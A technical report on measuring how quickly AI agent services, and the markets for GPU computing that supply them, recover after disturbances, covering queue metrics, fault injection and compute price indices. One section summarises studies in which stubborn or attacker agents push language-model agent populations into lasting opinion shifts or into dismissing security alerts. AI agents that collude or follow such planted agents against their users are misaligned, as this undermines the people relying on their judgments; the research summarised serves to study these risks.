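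Discarding recoveries that another event interrupts removes slow recoveries more often than fast ones. If disturbances occur at random, on average every ten minutes, and a full recovery takes three relaxation times, another event interrupts about one recovery in 14 when the recovery rate λ is 0.069 per second, and about one in six when it is 0.028. Statisticians call these observations "censored" and keep them in the analysis, which here means fitting the curve to the readings before the interruption.

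### Why incident duration is a poor substitute

The length of an incident includes the time people take to notice the problem, find its cause and repair it. *Incident Metrics*, in the software company GitLab's handbook, measures time to recovery from the start of the effect on customers until someone has mitigated it, with a target average of under 30 minutes. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a case study of Microsoft's cloud service Azure, treats the time to detect an incident as a separate stage. The same ambiguity exists outside computing. Liu and colleagues illustrate engineering resilience, the speed of recovery, with the Italian blackout of 2003, in which power returned to most places after several hours. Those hours include the work of restoring the supply, so they reflect how fast the engineers worked as well as how fast the grid recovered.

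The time human work takes varies a great deal. According to Surfing Complexity's *TTR* (2024), an article on a blog about software failures, a diagnosis can take minutes or hours depending on whether one person remembers a recent message or is on holiday. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) adds that if a few long incidents account for most of the downtime, the average of a sample may be far from the true average.

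Companies nevertheless use mean time to recovery (MTTR) to judge whether they are improving. In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), a report for Google, Davidovič tested how well this works by running simulations on data from three companies, which had 173, 103 and 609 incidents in 2019, according to slides by Nash. Each simulation compared two groups of incidents after shortening every incident in one group by 10%, so the improvement was always real. The group with the shortened incidents still had the longer mean in 38% of simulations for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third, as quoted in Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*.

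*Measuring Incident Duration*, a follow-up analysis to the report, approximates the second company's incident durations with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve is 1.25. The median incident lasts 70 minutes, the mean is 153 minutes, and 5% of incidents last more than nine hours. With 100 incidents, the standard error of the mean is about 30 minutes, twice the 15 minutes that a 10% improvement would save.

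Comparing the logarithms of durations works better but still requires large samples. In the same analysis, tests with 100 incidents per group detected a 10% improvement in 8% of simulations and a 50% improvement in 97.5%. Detecting the 10% improvement reliably took 4,000 incidents per group. At 100 incidents a year, that is 40 years of data before the change and another 40 after it. The analysis concludes that durations are more useful for comparing many organisations than for tracking one.

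Another disadvantage of using incident duration to measure λ is that relaxation is often a small part of it. Suppose a typical incident lasts 40 minutes, including 2 minutes to return to normal after the repair. If λ halves, the return takes 4 minutes and the incident lasts 42. With the same scatter in durations, an operator would need more than 10,000 incidents per period to detect this 5% difference. If the operator times the return to normal separately and the recovery rates have a standard deviation of 0.8, 21 incidents per period are enough.

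### Injecting faults on purpose

If suitable events are rare, an operator can create them, a practice called fault injection. The operator might switch off one server for ten seconds, add a short delay to some requests, or send a burst of artificial traffic. Three events a day would produce 21 in a week, but events on the same day are correlated, so two weeks may be necessary. The operator also controls the size of each disturbance and can choose periods when load is at a set level, which removes much of the scatter. Injecting faults at random times within those periods avoids confusing recovery with the effects of anything else that happens at a regular time, such as 09:00.

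The main risk is that a test causes the failure it was meant to warn of. A disturbance that the service survived last month may now trigger enough retries to keep it overloaded. The operator should therefore begin with small disturbances, set a latency at which the test stops automatically, and avoid testing during a real incident. Stopping a test removes the injected fault but not the retries that agents have already sent.

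Small disturbances are safer but give less precise estimates. With noise of 20 ms and λ = 0.069 per second, a disturbance of 400 ms stays above the noise for 43 seconds, but one of 100 ms does so for only 23. The smaller disturbance gives the fit about half as many useful readings, and most of them are closer to the noise, so the operator needs more tests. Each test delays some users' work.

Another way to limit the damage is to disturb only part of the system. Ecologists cannot responsibly disturb an entire lake to see how it recovers, so they have proposed clearing the vegetation from a small patch and timing its return. In their models, this local recovery can reflect how close the whole ecosystem is to a tipping point. The patch recovers partly because plants spread into it from its surroundings. Similarly, if an operator disturbs one of ten server groups, the other nine can take over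 its traffic, so the measured recovery will probably be faster than after a fault that affects all ten. Such tests are still comparable as long as the rest of the system has the same spare capacity each time.

In an agent ecosystem, the tests also affect parties who have not agreed to them. Agents that meet an injected fault may repeat resource-intensive work or switch to another provider, and those that remember failed calls may avoid the service for days. Frequent tests could therefore change the population whose recovery they are meant to measure. An operator can limit this by injecting faults only into artificial requests or the traffic of customers who have consented, but the result then leaves out how other agents react. Measuring λ at least needs only much gentler tests than the stress test that Isaacs and colleagues recommend to find out whether a service can get stuck.

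### Recovery experiments with living systems

Whether slow recovery indicates that a system is close to a tipping point is a separate matter from how to measure it. The theory is simplest for the saddle-node bifurcation. Near such a point, after a suitable choice of units, any system of this kind behaves approximately as

dx/dt = r − x²

where r is the distance of the outside conditions from the tipping point. The stable state is x = √r, and the slope of the right-hand side there gives

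λ = 2√r

The recovery rate λ falls to zero as r does, but not in proportion. When half the distance to the tipping point is gone, λ has fallen by only 29%, and it halves only when three-quarters is gone. Close to the tipping point, an analyst whose sample is just large enough to detect a halving of λ will therefore miss most of the approach.

The cyanobacteria in Boettiger and colleagues' review provide one of the clearest tests of whether recovery slows before collapse. Strong light inhibits the growth of these microbes, and above a critical light level the population collapses. The population recovered more slowly as it neared collapse, over a wide range of conditions. The autocorrelation of its ordinary fluctuations also rose, so the direct measurement and the proxy agreed. In a later experiment, *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* found that light-stressed cyanobacteria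 show hysteresis, meaning that the path back from collapse differs from the path into it, so restoring the conditions from just before the collapse may not restore the population.

Dai and colleagues (2012) mapped the conditions under which laboratory yeast populations survived or collapsed. Closer to the tipping point, the populations were more vulnerable to disturbance, and their fluctuations became larger and lasted longer. In this case, the speed of recovery and the size of the shock they could absorb declined together.

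Field evidence is harder to obtain because many conditions change at once outdoors. In *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation*, van Belzen and colleagues (2017) observed that plants in a natural tidal marsh regrew more slowly after disturbance where flooding put them under more stress. An agent service is more like this marsh than like a laboratory flask, though it has no equivalent of the long evolutionary history that fits plants to their environment.

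These experiments support the unadjusted recovery rate more than the adjusted one. Light and flooding are outside pressures, as offered load is for a service, and recovery slowed because the pressure rose. None of the experiments tested whether recovery at a given pressure had changed. The researchers also chose systems with a known tipping point, which an operator cannot count on having, so the experiments provide no estimate of how often recovery slows when no collapse is coming.

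### Recovery in populations of language-model agents

Agents can also spread a disturbance themselves. If one agent's behaviour depends on what others do, a temporary disturbance may change how the whole population behaves, and that behaviour may or may not return to normal afterwards. Recovery here is judged by what the agents decide, so a service can have normal latency while its agents still behave very differently from usual.

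De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated populations of 50 agents that each hold one of two opposing opinions. In each step, one randomly chosen agent sees the current opinions of all the others and states which opinion it supports, with no memory of earlier steps. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions, with topics ranging from gun control to tea and coffee. Where a model had a reasoning setting, they turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum.

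Researchers tested recovery by adding "stubborn" agents that always support one opinion and later removing them. With the language model Gemma 3 27B and the opinions "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", 35 stubborn agents shifted the population to the opinion it did not normally choose, and it stayed there after they were removed. With renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents shifted the population only temporarily, and it returned to favouring renewable energy after they were removed.

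A simple formula accounts for both results. Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so that it ranges from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias. De Marzo and colleagues fitted this curve to almost all combinations of model and opinions. If β is above 1 and h is small enough, the population has two stable states, one for each opinion. For β = 2, this requires a bias of less than about 0.27 in either direction. Starting 20 pairs per model from a strong majority for the opinion the model disfavours, the researchers found that the predicted limit separated the pairs that stayed there from those that reverted.

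The formula also implies a recovery rate. If t counts rounds in which each agent answers once on average, the average opinion follows

dm/dt = tanh[β(m + h)] − m

and a small deviation from a stable value m* decays at the rate

λ = 1 − β(1 − m*²)

The table gives this rate for β = 2.

| Bias h | λ in the favoured state | λ in the disfavoured state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.93 per round | 0.53 per round |
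| 0.25 | 0.94 per round | 0.29 per round |
| 0.30 | 0.95 per round | No stable state |

A population that holds the disfavoured opinion recovers increasingly slowly from small pushes as that state approaches the point where it disappears. This is called critical slowing down. But someone monitoring a healthy population sees only the middle column, where the recovery rate barely changes, even though the population can get stuck after a large push at h = 0.20 but not at h = 0.30. This difference would show up in measurements of how individual agents respond to different majorities, but not in the timing of small recoveries.

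The number of vulnerable models depends on the topic. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs lay in the region with two stable states, compared with about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for the ChatGPT model in the study. In some cases, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the population were enough to tip it from one stable state to the other.

The researchers also gradually increased and then decreased the number of stubborn agents, and the population switched opinions at different points on the way up and down. Part of this gap may come from the speed of the experiment. The population had 50 update steps to settle at each level, and if a step is one agent's answer, as in the rest of the paper, each agent answered only about once. A population that recovers slowly would lag behind the change and appear to have more hysteresis than it has. The runs in which the stubborn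 agents left altogether are better evidence that the shift can last.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, in which variance and autocorrelation gave hardly any warning of coming shifts, reports populations that do return to near their expected behavior after an attack. Twelve agents, all running the language model Llama 3.1 8B, decide in pairs whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, and each remembers its last five interactions. After an initial period, six attackers that always dismiss the alert replace six honest agents. Magistrali and Shani replaced the attackers with new honest agents after either 5 or 30 rounds, in eight runs each. By the last five of 30 recovery rounds, the average probability of dismissal was again close to the level they had predicted from the period without attackers, and the longer attack had left no clear lasting effect.

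Other results in the paper are less clear. In a second scenario, the effect of the attack's length exceeded the limit the researchers had set. In four runs they removed the attackers without replacing them, and all four populations later went back to dismissing the alert for several rounds in a row. This may be partly due to chance, because only six agents remained in these runs and it took just five of them dismissing the alert in three successive rounds to count as a return. The researchers' fitted model has a single stable state, but their margin of error does not exclude a second one.

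The two studies are compatible. De Marzo and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, and on the pair about gender and sex its populations reverted where those of Gemma 3 27B got stuck. So whether a push has lasting effects seems to depend on the model and the question as well as the push. Memory is another difference. In Magistrali and Shani's simulation, an agent takes part in about two interactions a round, so its five memories of the attack are gone after two or three rounds. Commercial agents may keep records for months, and their populations could take far longer to recover.

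Related experiments measure how large a group it takes to overturn a convention. In the naming game, pairs of agents earn points for choosing the same word, and the population usually settles on one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this game with language models and found that small committed minorities could overturn an established convention, according to *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the size of the minority varied from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model.

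Passaro and colleagues simulated the same game with up to 100,000 agents, whose choices followed response probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four language models. They varied which agents could interact with each other. In a network where some agents had many more contacts than others, the median committed minority needed to overturn a convention was 3% if it occupied the best-connected positions, 16% if it was placed at random and 35% if it occupied the least-connected positions. Because the minority stayed in the population throughout, these figures measure how large a shock a convention can withstand, not whether the old convention would return if the minority left.

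The same simulations suggest that recovery could be slower when each agent has few contacts, a cause that no load metric would reveal. For three of the four models, populations with fewer contacts per agent took longer to agree. With four contacts per agent, populations of one model took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as when all agents could interact, depending on the words. With 16 contacts, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. The simulations measured the time to form a new convention, not to restore one, but both depend on how quickly agents learn what the others are doing. If an update to a popular framework made agents consult fewer partners, the ecosystem might recover more slowly even if the agents, load and capacity stayed the same.

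Estimating λ requires following a population through repeated small shocks at a constant load, which none of these experiments did. Akkil and colleagues' simulated town could provide such data. Its operators can stage an infrastructure failure or a sudden resource shortage and record how the agents respond over days or weeks, but the 15-day study that introduced the town varied only the language models.

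## What error rates, message rates, latencies and compute prices can show

For any metric, operators can ask what affects its level, what else affects its fluctuations, whether its return after a disturbance reflects the system's recovery, and what they have to record alongside it. The answers differ so much from metric to metric that two metrics can give different relaxation times for the same incident.

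### Error rates and completed work

The share of tool calls that fail can change without a matching change in the share of tasks that fail. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system of three cooperating agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. In one run, a third of the tool calls returned errors, yet the agents still produced an answer. In another, every search and page visit succeeded, but the agents kept repeating the same ones and the run ended without an answer. On the easiest tasks, the average tool-error rate was 19% and 42% of runs failed. On the hardest, the tool-error rate was 11% and 46% of runs failed. An error rate can therefore change because the tasks have changed.

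An error rate's return to normal is a poor measure of recovery because errors often start and stop at a threshold. Suppose agents give up on any request that takes longer than 5 seconds. A deployment raises latency from 2 to 10 seconds, and the excess decays exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per minute. If all requests at a given moment take equally long, every request fails for 4.9 minutes. Then none fail, although latency is still almost 3 seconds above normal. If the deployment had added only 4 seconds, the errors would have stopped after 1.4 minutes. An operator who fits a recovery rate to the errors would mostly measure the size of the disturbance and the agents' timeout.

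Completed useful work, the number of tasks per minute that end with a result the user can use, is closer to what users care about but harder to measure. In 98 of the 165 runs, the agents gave an answer that the system itself marked as usable. Li and colleagues used a language model to compare 30 of these answers with the reference answers. It rated only 12 correct, including six of ten on the easiest tasks and two of ten on the hardest. The sample is small and covers one agent system, but it suggests that a count of finished tasks can greatly overstate useful work.

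The completion rate also returns to normal before the service has fully recovered. Suppose users start 60 tasks a minute, the service can complete 75, and an outage stops it for ten minutes. After the repair, the service completes 75 tasks a minute for 40 minutes while it works through the 600 delayed tasks. During that time the completion rate is a quarter above normal, even though users are still waiting. The number of tasks started but not yet finished shows when the service has recovered, provided the operator counts cancelled tasks separately.

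### Message rates and retries

The message rate depends on outside demand and on the branching ratio. The speed at which it returns to its usual level after a burst shows how quickly agents' reactions to one another die out. That speed provides information about the servers only where agents wait for answers.

A rate limit also changes how the message rate fluctuates. If the rate is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 messages a second and a standard deviation of 100, a new limit of 1,100 cuts the variance of the accepted message rate by a quarter. An analyst who didn't know about the limit could mistake this for faster recovery. Analysts should therefore record the number of outside tasks, the message that triggered each message, and any refusals alongside the message rate.

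Retries normally make up almost none of a service's traffic, so everyday changes in their share contain little information. After a disturbance, that share becomes one of the most useful metrics. If it stays high after the trigger has gone and outside demand is back to normal, the service is probably in a retry storm. But the share also rises when a developer shortens a timeout, so the operator also needs to record timeout settings and whether each retry succeeded. Li and colleagues track retry outcomes separately from tool errors because an unreliable tool needs a different repair from an ineffective response to its failures.

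### Latency and queues

Operators usually watch the median latency and the tail, such as the 99th percentile, which only 1% of requests exceed. In the simplest queue, if the server takes requests in order of arrival, the 99th percentile is 6.6 times the median at any load, so heavier load raises both by the same factor. If only the tail rises, the cause is probably something that affects few requests, such as one faulty server or a few very long tasks.

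Latency percentiles recover in jumps. Suppose a failover makes 10% of requests slow, and this share decays exponentially at 0.2 per minute as caches refill. The median hardly moves, while the 95th percentile drops back abruptly after 3.5 minutes and the 99th after 11.5. The operator should therefore fit the decay to the share of slow requests rather than to a percentile. The log must also include requests that never finished, or the latency data will omit the worst cases during an incident.

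Queue length follows recovery more directly, because a long queue shrinks at the rate of the spare capacity, c − a. The age of the oldest waiting request is even more convenient. Suppose a server with a capacity of 100 requests a second receives 80 and stops for a minute. When it restarts, the oldest request is 60 seconds old. Each second the server handles 100 requests, which arrived over 1.25 seconds, so the age falls by 0.25 seconds per second and reaches zero after four minutes. In general,

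fall in age per second = 1/ρ − 1

An operator can calculate utilisation from this slope without knowing the server's capacity. If the age falls by only 0.11 seconds per second after a later outage, ρ has risen from 0.8 to 0.9. ρ includes retries, so the slope doesn't show whether outside demand or a retry loop caused the rise.

The calculation assumes that the server handles requests in the order they arrive. If it prioritizes some requests, a low-priority one can wait for days even when the queue is short. Queue metrics also miss requests that the service has refused, because those wait in the agents' own programs. The operator therefore has to record refusals too, and has to measure the amount of work in the queue as well as the number of requests.

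### How providers price computing capacity

Agents run mostly on rented graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. Much of the price data is for the H100. The A100 is older, and the H200, B200 and B300 are newer.

A list price is what a provider posts for on-demand capacity, and it changes in announced steps. The cloud company Nebius told customers that on 1 October 2026 the hourly price of an H100 would rise from $3.85 to $4.50, and that of a B200 from $7.15 to $8.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Such steps make the usual proxies meaningless, because the price isn't returning to anything. In 100 daily readings with a single step in the middle, AC1 is 0.97, which converts to a relaxation time of 33 days.

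With a reserved contract, the customer commits to months or years at a fixed rate. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, the research company SemiAnalysis describes price series for terms of up to five years, which it builds by surveying providers and buyers. A contract price reflects the market at the time of signing, so a brief disturbance affects these prices only if someone signs a contract during it.

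A spot price applies to spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice. It can change quickly, at least in principle.

The level of all these prices mainly records how scarce capacity is. Suppose demand falls by about ε% when the price rises by 1%. The price at which demand equals capacity is then

price/normal price = (demand/capacity)^(1/ε)

where demand is what customers would want at the normal price, as a multiple of normal capacity. If ε is 0.5, losing 10% of capacity raises the price by 23%, and so does an 11% growth in demand. The formula contains no recovery rate. It also shows why price swings can grow without any change in recovery: if customers become less sensitive to price and ε falls to 0.25, the same loss of capacity raises the price by 52%.

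### Rental indices in 2026

Rental indices, which combine the prices of many providers, mostly show large increases for 2026, but their figures do not agree. The Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports data from the company Silicon Data in which the H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to close to $3 in August. The B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

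Another provider, Ornn Data, shows steeper rises for some chips. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that by October prices had risen 143% for the H200, 111% for the B200, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100. For the first three, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 160%, 120% and 35%. Both articles cite the investment company Andreessen Horowitz, which used Ornn's data. According to Asianet Newsable, the range from 9% to 143% compares prices with what they would have been if the chips had lost value steadily over six years, so part of the disagreement may come from different points of comparison.

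In the first quarter, measures of compute prices diverged. Ornn's H100 price fell to about 23% below its January level. The composite index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* hardly moved, at $2.82 in January, $2.83 in February and $2.80 in March. Contract prices, apparently for one-year terms, rose from $1.50–2.05 to $2.00–2.70. SemiAnalysis also marked on-demand H100s as sold out from February. A buyer without a contract would have noticed this shortage at once, but it is not visible in the composite index.

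Some of these differences come from how the indices are built. The SemiAnalysis composite is an hourly weighted average in which the largest clouds count most. If a provider's price is missing, the index reuses the last one for a limited time. It also excludes implausible jumps and blends in each new survey result gradually. These rules make the index more robust, but they also add persistence.

A draft method for CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) deliberately avoids smoothing. It averages the current on-demand quotes of 15 providers and marketplaces every hour, excludes the largest clouds and limits each provider to a quarter of the weight. But old quotes remain valid for up to 24 hours, and the calculation drops a provider whose average price changes by more than 33% in one step. If a shortage led every provider to raise prices by 40% within an hour, the index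 would repeat its previous value and miss a shock from which an analyst might measure recovery.

Silicon Data (2025) adjusts on-demand prices for location, cluster size, the connections between chips and differences in machine performance. These adjustments make price levels easier to compare, but the company recalibrated its past values in December 2025, so an analysis that combines data downloaded before and after the recalibration could show a price change that never happened. Some quotes hardly move. In September 2026, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reported that all 19 prices in its Chinese index were unchanged from the previous trading day.

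Missing price quotes distort a benchmark's fluctuations more than its level. Wong (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations*, hid some of the daily asking prices from the marketplace Vast.ai and compared the resulting benchmark with the complete one over 190 days. With 20% of the quotes hidden at random, the level was off by about 5%. Wong tried two ways of filling gaps in the benchmark. Carrying its last value forward made it 2.4 times as volatile as the complete series, and the direction of change was wrong half of the time. Using the median of the past seven days reduced volatility to 0.8 times the true value, but the direction was wrong 60% of the time. A change in how many quotes arrive, or in how the publisher fills the gaps, can therefore look like a change in the market. Carrying forward the last quote for each group of machines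 reduced the error to about 1%, which is a reason for publishers to keep the individual series.

### Spot prices and the seller's rule

Spot prices look more promising because they could respond to a shortage within minutes. AWS began auctioning spare computers in 2009. *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model*, by Chelupati and Pary, says that the price was then the highest bid AWS had not fulfilled, and that it fluctuated often.

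*Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues, 2011) doubted that bids explained most of this movement. It argued that AWS usually set the price itself through a hidden minimum that changed at random within a fixed band. For one group of machines, the data fit a simple formula in which each price change tended to be followed by one about 70% as large in the opposite direction. The prices also had no weekly cycle, which real demand would probably have produced. The paper estimated that the prices were consistent with an artificial rule 98% of the time. This is an inference from price patterns, and it contradicts Amazon's own description. If it is correct, these prices tended to fall back after a rise because of a randomized formula, so the fall was not evidence that the system had recovered from high demand.

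AWS ended the auctions in late 2017. Spot prices now "adjust gradually based on long-term trends in supply and demand", according to AWS's *View Spot Instance pricing history*, and customers never pay more than the on-demand price. Chelupati and Pary, writing for AWS, give the time scale as "days and weeks". AWS keeps the exact rule secret, but *Cloud Index Tracking* (2018) concludes that prices follow long-term changes in idle capacity and no longer respond to customers' bids.

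Baughman, Caton and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing the 2017 Changes to AWS Spot Market Pricing*, compared the three months before the transition with the three months after it. Each price lasted more than 85 times as long after the transition, and the typical standard deviation fell from 87.9% of the mean price to 7.9%. The weekly pattern in the timing of price changes almost disappeared. An analyst looking only at the prices would have seen much lower variance and much greater persistence, but a new pricing policy caused both.

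A posted price that the seller adjusts slowly shows little of the market's recovery. Suppose the price that would balance supply and demand jumps from $2 to $4 after an outage, then returns to $2 with a relaxation time of 6 hours. The seller moves the posted price towards this balancing price with a relaxation time of one week. The table compares this case with a slower recovery.

| Relaxation time of balancing price | Peak of posted price | Time of peak | Final decay of posted price |
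|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $2.06 | 21 hours after the outage | Relaxation time of one week |
| 12 hours | $2.12 | 34 hours after the outage | Relaxation time of one week |

The market recovers half as fast in the second row, but the posted price returns to normal at the same rate in both. Only the height and timing of a small bump differ, and a larger outage would also raise the bump. Everyday fluctuations in the posted price are no more informative. The seller's rule alone would give the posted price an hourly AC1 of 0.994, even if the balancing price varied independently from hour to hour.

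The table on AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances Pricing* refreshes every five minutes, but when a price adjusts over days, each new reading adds hardly any information. A longer record would help, but AWS publishes only 90 days of history. If the relaxation time is a week, 90 days cover about 13 relaxation times, and the estimated rate has an error of about 40%. That estimate also describes AWS's pricing rule.

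Interruptions are a better sign of shortage than spot prices. AWS can take a machine back, with two minutes' notice, without any change in price. *SpotLake* (2022), which describes an archive of spot data, therefore warns that prices no longer represent interruptions. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) says that customers are not told the reason for an interruption. An analyst could still record how many requests for machines succeed and how long the machines run before they are taken back.

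### When the return of a price could measure recovery

A spot price could measure recovery if frequent auctions set it and the seller did not smooth it. Rackspace's *History of Spot Instances* says that Microsoft and Google, like AWS, manage their own spot prices, so spot prices on the largest clouds do not meet this condition.

Suppose a market does hold an auction every minute. A power fault removes 10% of its capacity for an hour, and with ε = 0.5 the price rises from $2.00 to $2.47. When the power returns, capacity is back to normal at once, but the price remains high because customers now run the jobs they postponed. If it falls to $2.12 after 30 minutes, the recovery rate is

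λ = ln(0.47/0.12)/30 = 0.046 per minute

and the relaxation time is 22 minutes. If the same kind of fault later has a relaxation time of 50 minutes at similar demand, the market is taking longer to absorb postponed work.

To make this comparison, the analyst needs a source other than the price for when capacity was lost and restored, because until capacity returns, the price mainly reflects how long the repair takes. The analyst also needs to know how many jobs customers completed, because the price also falls when customers give up. An update to a popular bidding program could also change how quickly the price returns to normal, even if the supply of computing stays the same.

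Slower price movements reflect other processes. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*, H200 prices jumped in late May 2026, fell by about a quarter and then rose again. The fall looks like a return to normal after a shock, but the data do not show whether demand fell, new chips arrived or customers switched to another model. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) assumes in its simulations that the price of model output returns to its long-term level with a half-life of about three months. Even if this were right, the half-life would reflect costs and investment, which change far more slowly than a queue recovers.

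Trading in futures could produce faster price data. CME Group (2026) planned to launch contracts on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices on 5 October 2026, each representing a month of rent. The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that the contracts would not have regulatory approval in time. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that the regulator was still considering how to treat such products in late October. Even if the contracts trade, brief disturbances would hardly affect them. If a contract settles on the month's average price, the $2 jump with a relaxation time of 6 hours adds less than 2 cents to the settlement price.

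### Sampling intervals

A metric averaged over five minutes cannot show a relaxation time of ten seconds. Suppose a disturbance adds 400 ms to latency and the excess decays with that relaxation time. The five-minute average rises by 13 ms for one reading, then returns to normal. If the relaxation time doubles, the average rises by 27 ms, but it would rise by the same amount if the disturbance were twice as large.

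Autocorrelation does not solve the problem. In the linear recovery model, averages over consecutive intervals have

AC1 = (1 − exp(−w))²/(2(w − 1 + exp(−w)))

where w is the length of the interval divided by the relaxation time.

| Averaging interval | AC1 if relaxation takes 10 s | AC1 if relaxation takes 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 10 seconds | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1 minute | 0.10 | 0.22 |
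| 5 minutes | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With five-minute averages, an operator would need about five months of data on each side of the change to detect the doubling reliably, even under perfectly steady conditions. With ten-second averages, less than an hour and a half on each side is enough, but very short intervals increase the measurement error.

The interval should therefore be no longer than the shortest relaxation time of interest. Most price data are too infrequent for studying queues. The SemiAnalysis and CF Benchmarks indices are hourly, and S&P Global Energy announced that it would assess prices for four Nvidia chips once a day, at 1:30 p.m. Central Time.

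### What outsiders can see

Individual providers hold most of the useful records. A model company can see its own queues but not those of the search service its customers' agents call, and neither company knows how many agents have switched to a competitor. Anyone who wants to follow the whole ecosystem has to rely mainly on prices, status pages and outside probes.

Status pages give approximate times and name the affected services, which helps match incidents across providers. But they are a poor source of relaxation times, as the GitHub failover showed.

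An observer can get better data from probes by sending the same short request to several providers every ten seconds and recording the latency and any errors. These 8,640 daily requests per provider show when service returns to normal after an incident and whether a fault at one provider slows the others. But they can't distinguish heavy load from lost capacity, since the observer knows neither. They may also miss problems that affect only long tasks, other regions or customers with a different priority.

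Access rules also limit outside measurements. According to *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models*, AWS allowed only 50 price queries a day through its programming interface, or about one every 29 minutes. Providers could fill many of these gaps by publishing a few figures, such as first attempts, retries and completed tasks per minute, in a common format. This would not reveal what customers' agents are doing.

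### Three services with doubled latency

Suppose three services each used to receive 30 requests a minute, with an average processing time of 1 second and an average latency of 2 seconds. Each behaves like an M/M/1 queue, the simplest standard model of a single server. Average latency has now risen to 4 seconds at all three. At the first, agents send half as many requests, but each takes twice as long to process. At the second, demand has risen by 50%. At the third, outside demand is unchanged, but agents retry more often.

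| Record | Before | Longer tasks | Higher utilisation | Retry loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average latency | 2 s | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| First attempts per minute | 30 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| All attempts per minute | 30 | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| Average processing time | 1 s | 2 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Average waiting time | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Share of time the server is busy | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Time to clear the queue after a one-minute pause | 1 min | 1 min | 3 min | More than 3 min |

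The service with higher utilisation and the service with the retry loop have the same latency, total traffic and hardware use. Only the count of first attempts clearly distinguishes them. The service with longer tasks is less busy and clears its queue as quickly as before, because the same amount of work is waiting in fewer requests.

An operator can check the records in this order, beginning with those that are easiest to obtain:

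1. Split latency into waiting and processing time, and compare processing time with the number of tokens. If both have doubled, tasks have become longer. If processing takes longer for the same tokens, the cause may be a slower machine.
2. Count first attempts and retries separately. More first attempts indicate growth in demand, while more retries at a constant number of first attempts indicate a loop.
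3. Compare latency with its usual value at the current number of first attempts. At 45 a minute, 4 seconds is normal for this server. At 30, it is twice the normal value.
4. Time the recovery after several routine deployments, and compare it with earlier deployments at the same offered load.
5. If doubt remains, limit retries for a small group of consenting customers with its own server. If a retry loop is the cause, their latency should fall without extra capacity.

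Test requests alone could mislead the operator at the first step. If a test request always takes 1 second to process, its response time would still rise from 2 to 3 seconds at the service with longer tasks, because it has to wait behind them. The operator might conclude that the machine has a fault.

The recovery times in the table are averages. If recovery rates vary as widely as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in their logarithm, reliably detecting a rise from 1 to 3 minutes takes about nine deployments before the change and nine after. For the retry loop, 3 minutes is a lower limit, because more agents time out during the pause and the queue may never clear.

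The diagnosis depends most on recognising retries. If the operator mistakes them for new requests, it counts 45 first attempts a minute, and the retry loop looks like growth in demand. If the agents' developers share the number of tasks that users start, that number can help the operator tell the two apart. An outside observer who can only probe the services would see similar latencies at both and could not distinguish them.

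The causes can also occur together. Longer tasks make everyone wait longer, some waits exceed the agents' timeouts, and the resulting retries raise utilisation. Detailed logs may show which change came first, but the order does not determine how much each contributes. Temporarily limiting retries gives a rough estimate of their contribution, because the remaining latency comes from the tasks and outside demand.

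### The metrics compared

The table applies the four questions to each metric.

| Metric | What moves its level | What else moves its fluctuations | Does its return reflect recovery? | What to record beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | Faults, harder tasks | Number of tasks | Partly, but it depends on the agents' retries | Task type, correctness of results |
| Failed attempts | Faults, timeouts, retries | Number of attempts, refusals | Only while latency is above a threshold | First attempts, timeout settings |
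| Message rate | Outside demand, agents' reactions | Bursts, rate limits | Yes for agents' reactions, less so for servers | Outside tasks, parent messages, refusals |
| Median latency | Task length, utilisation | Bursts, mix of tasks | Yes, if the disturbance affects most requests | Tokens, waiting and processing time |
| Tail latency | Long tasks, faults in a few servers | Number of requests | Often in jumps | Share of slow requests, unfinished requests |
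| Queue length | Spare capacity, bursts | Mix of tasks, queue limits | Yes, often at a constant rate | Work in the queue, refusals |
| Age of oldest request | Length of interruptions, spare capacity | Priorities | Yes, if the server keeps the order of arrival | Order of processing, retries |
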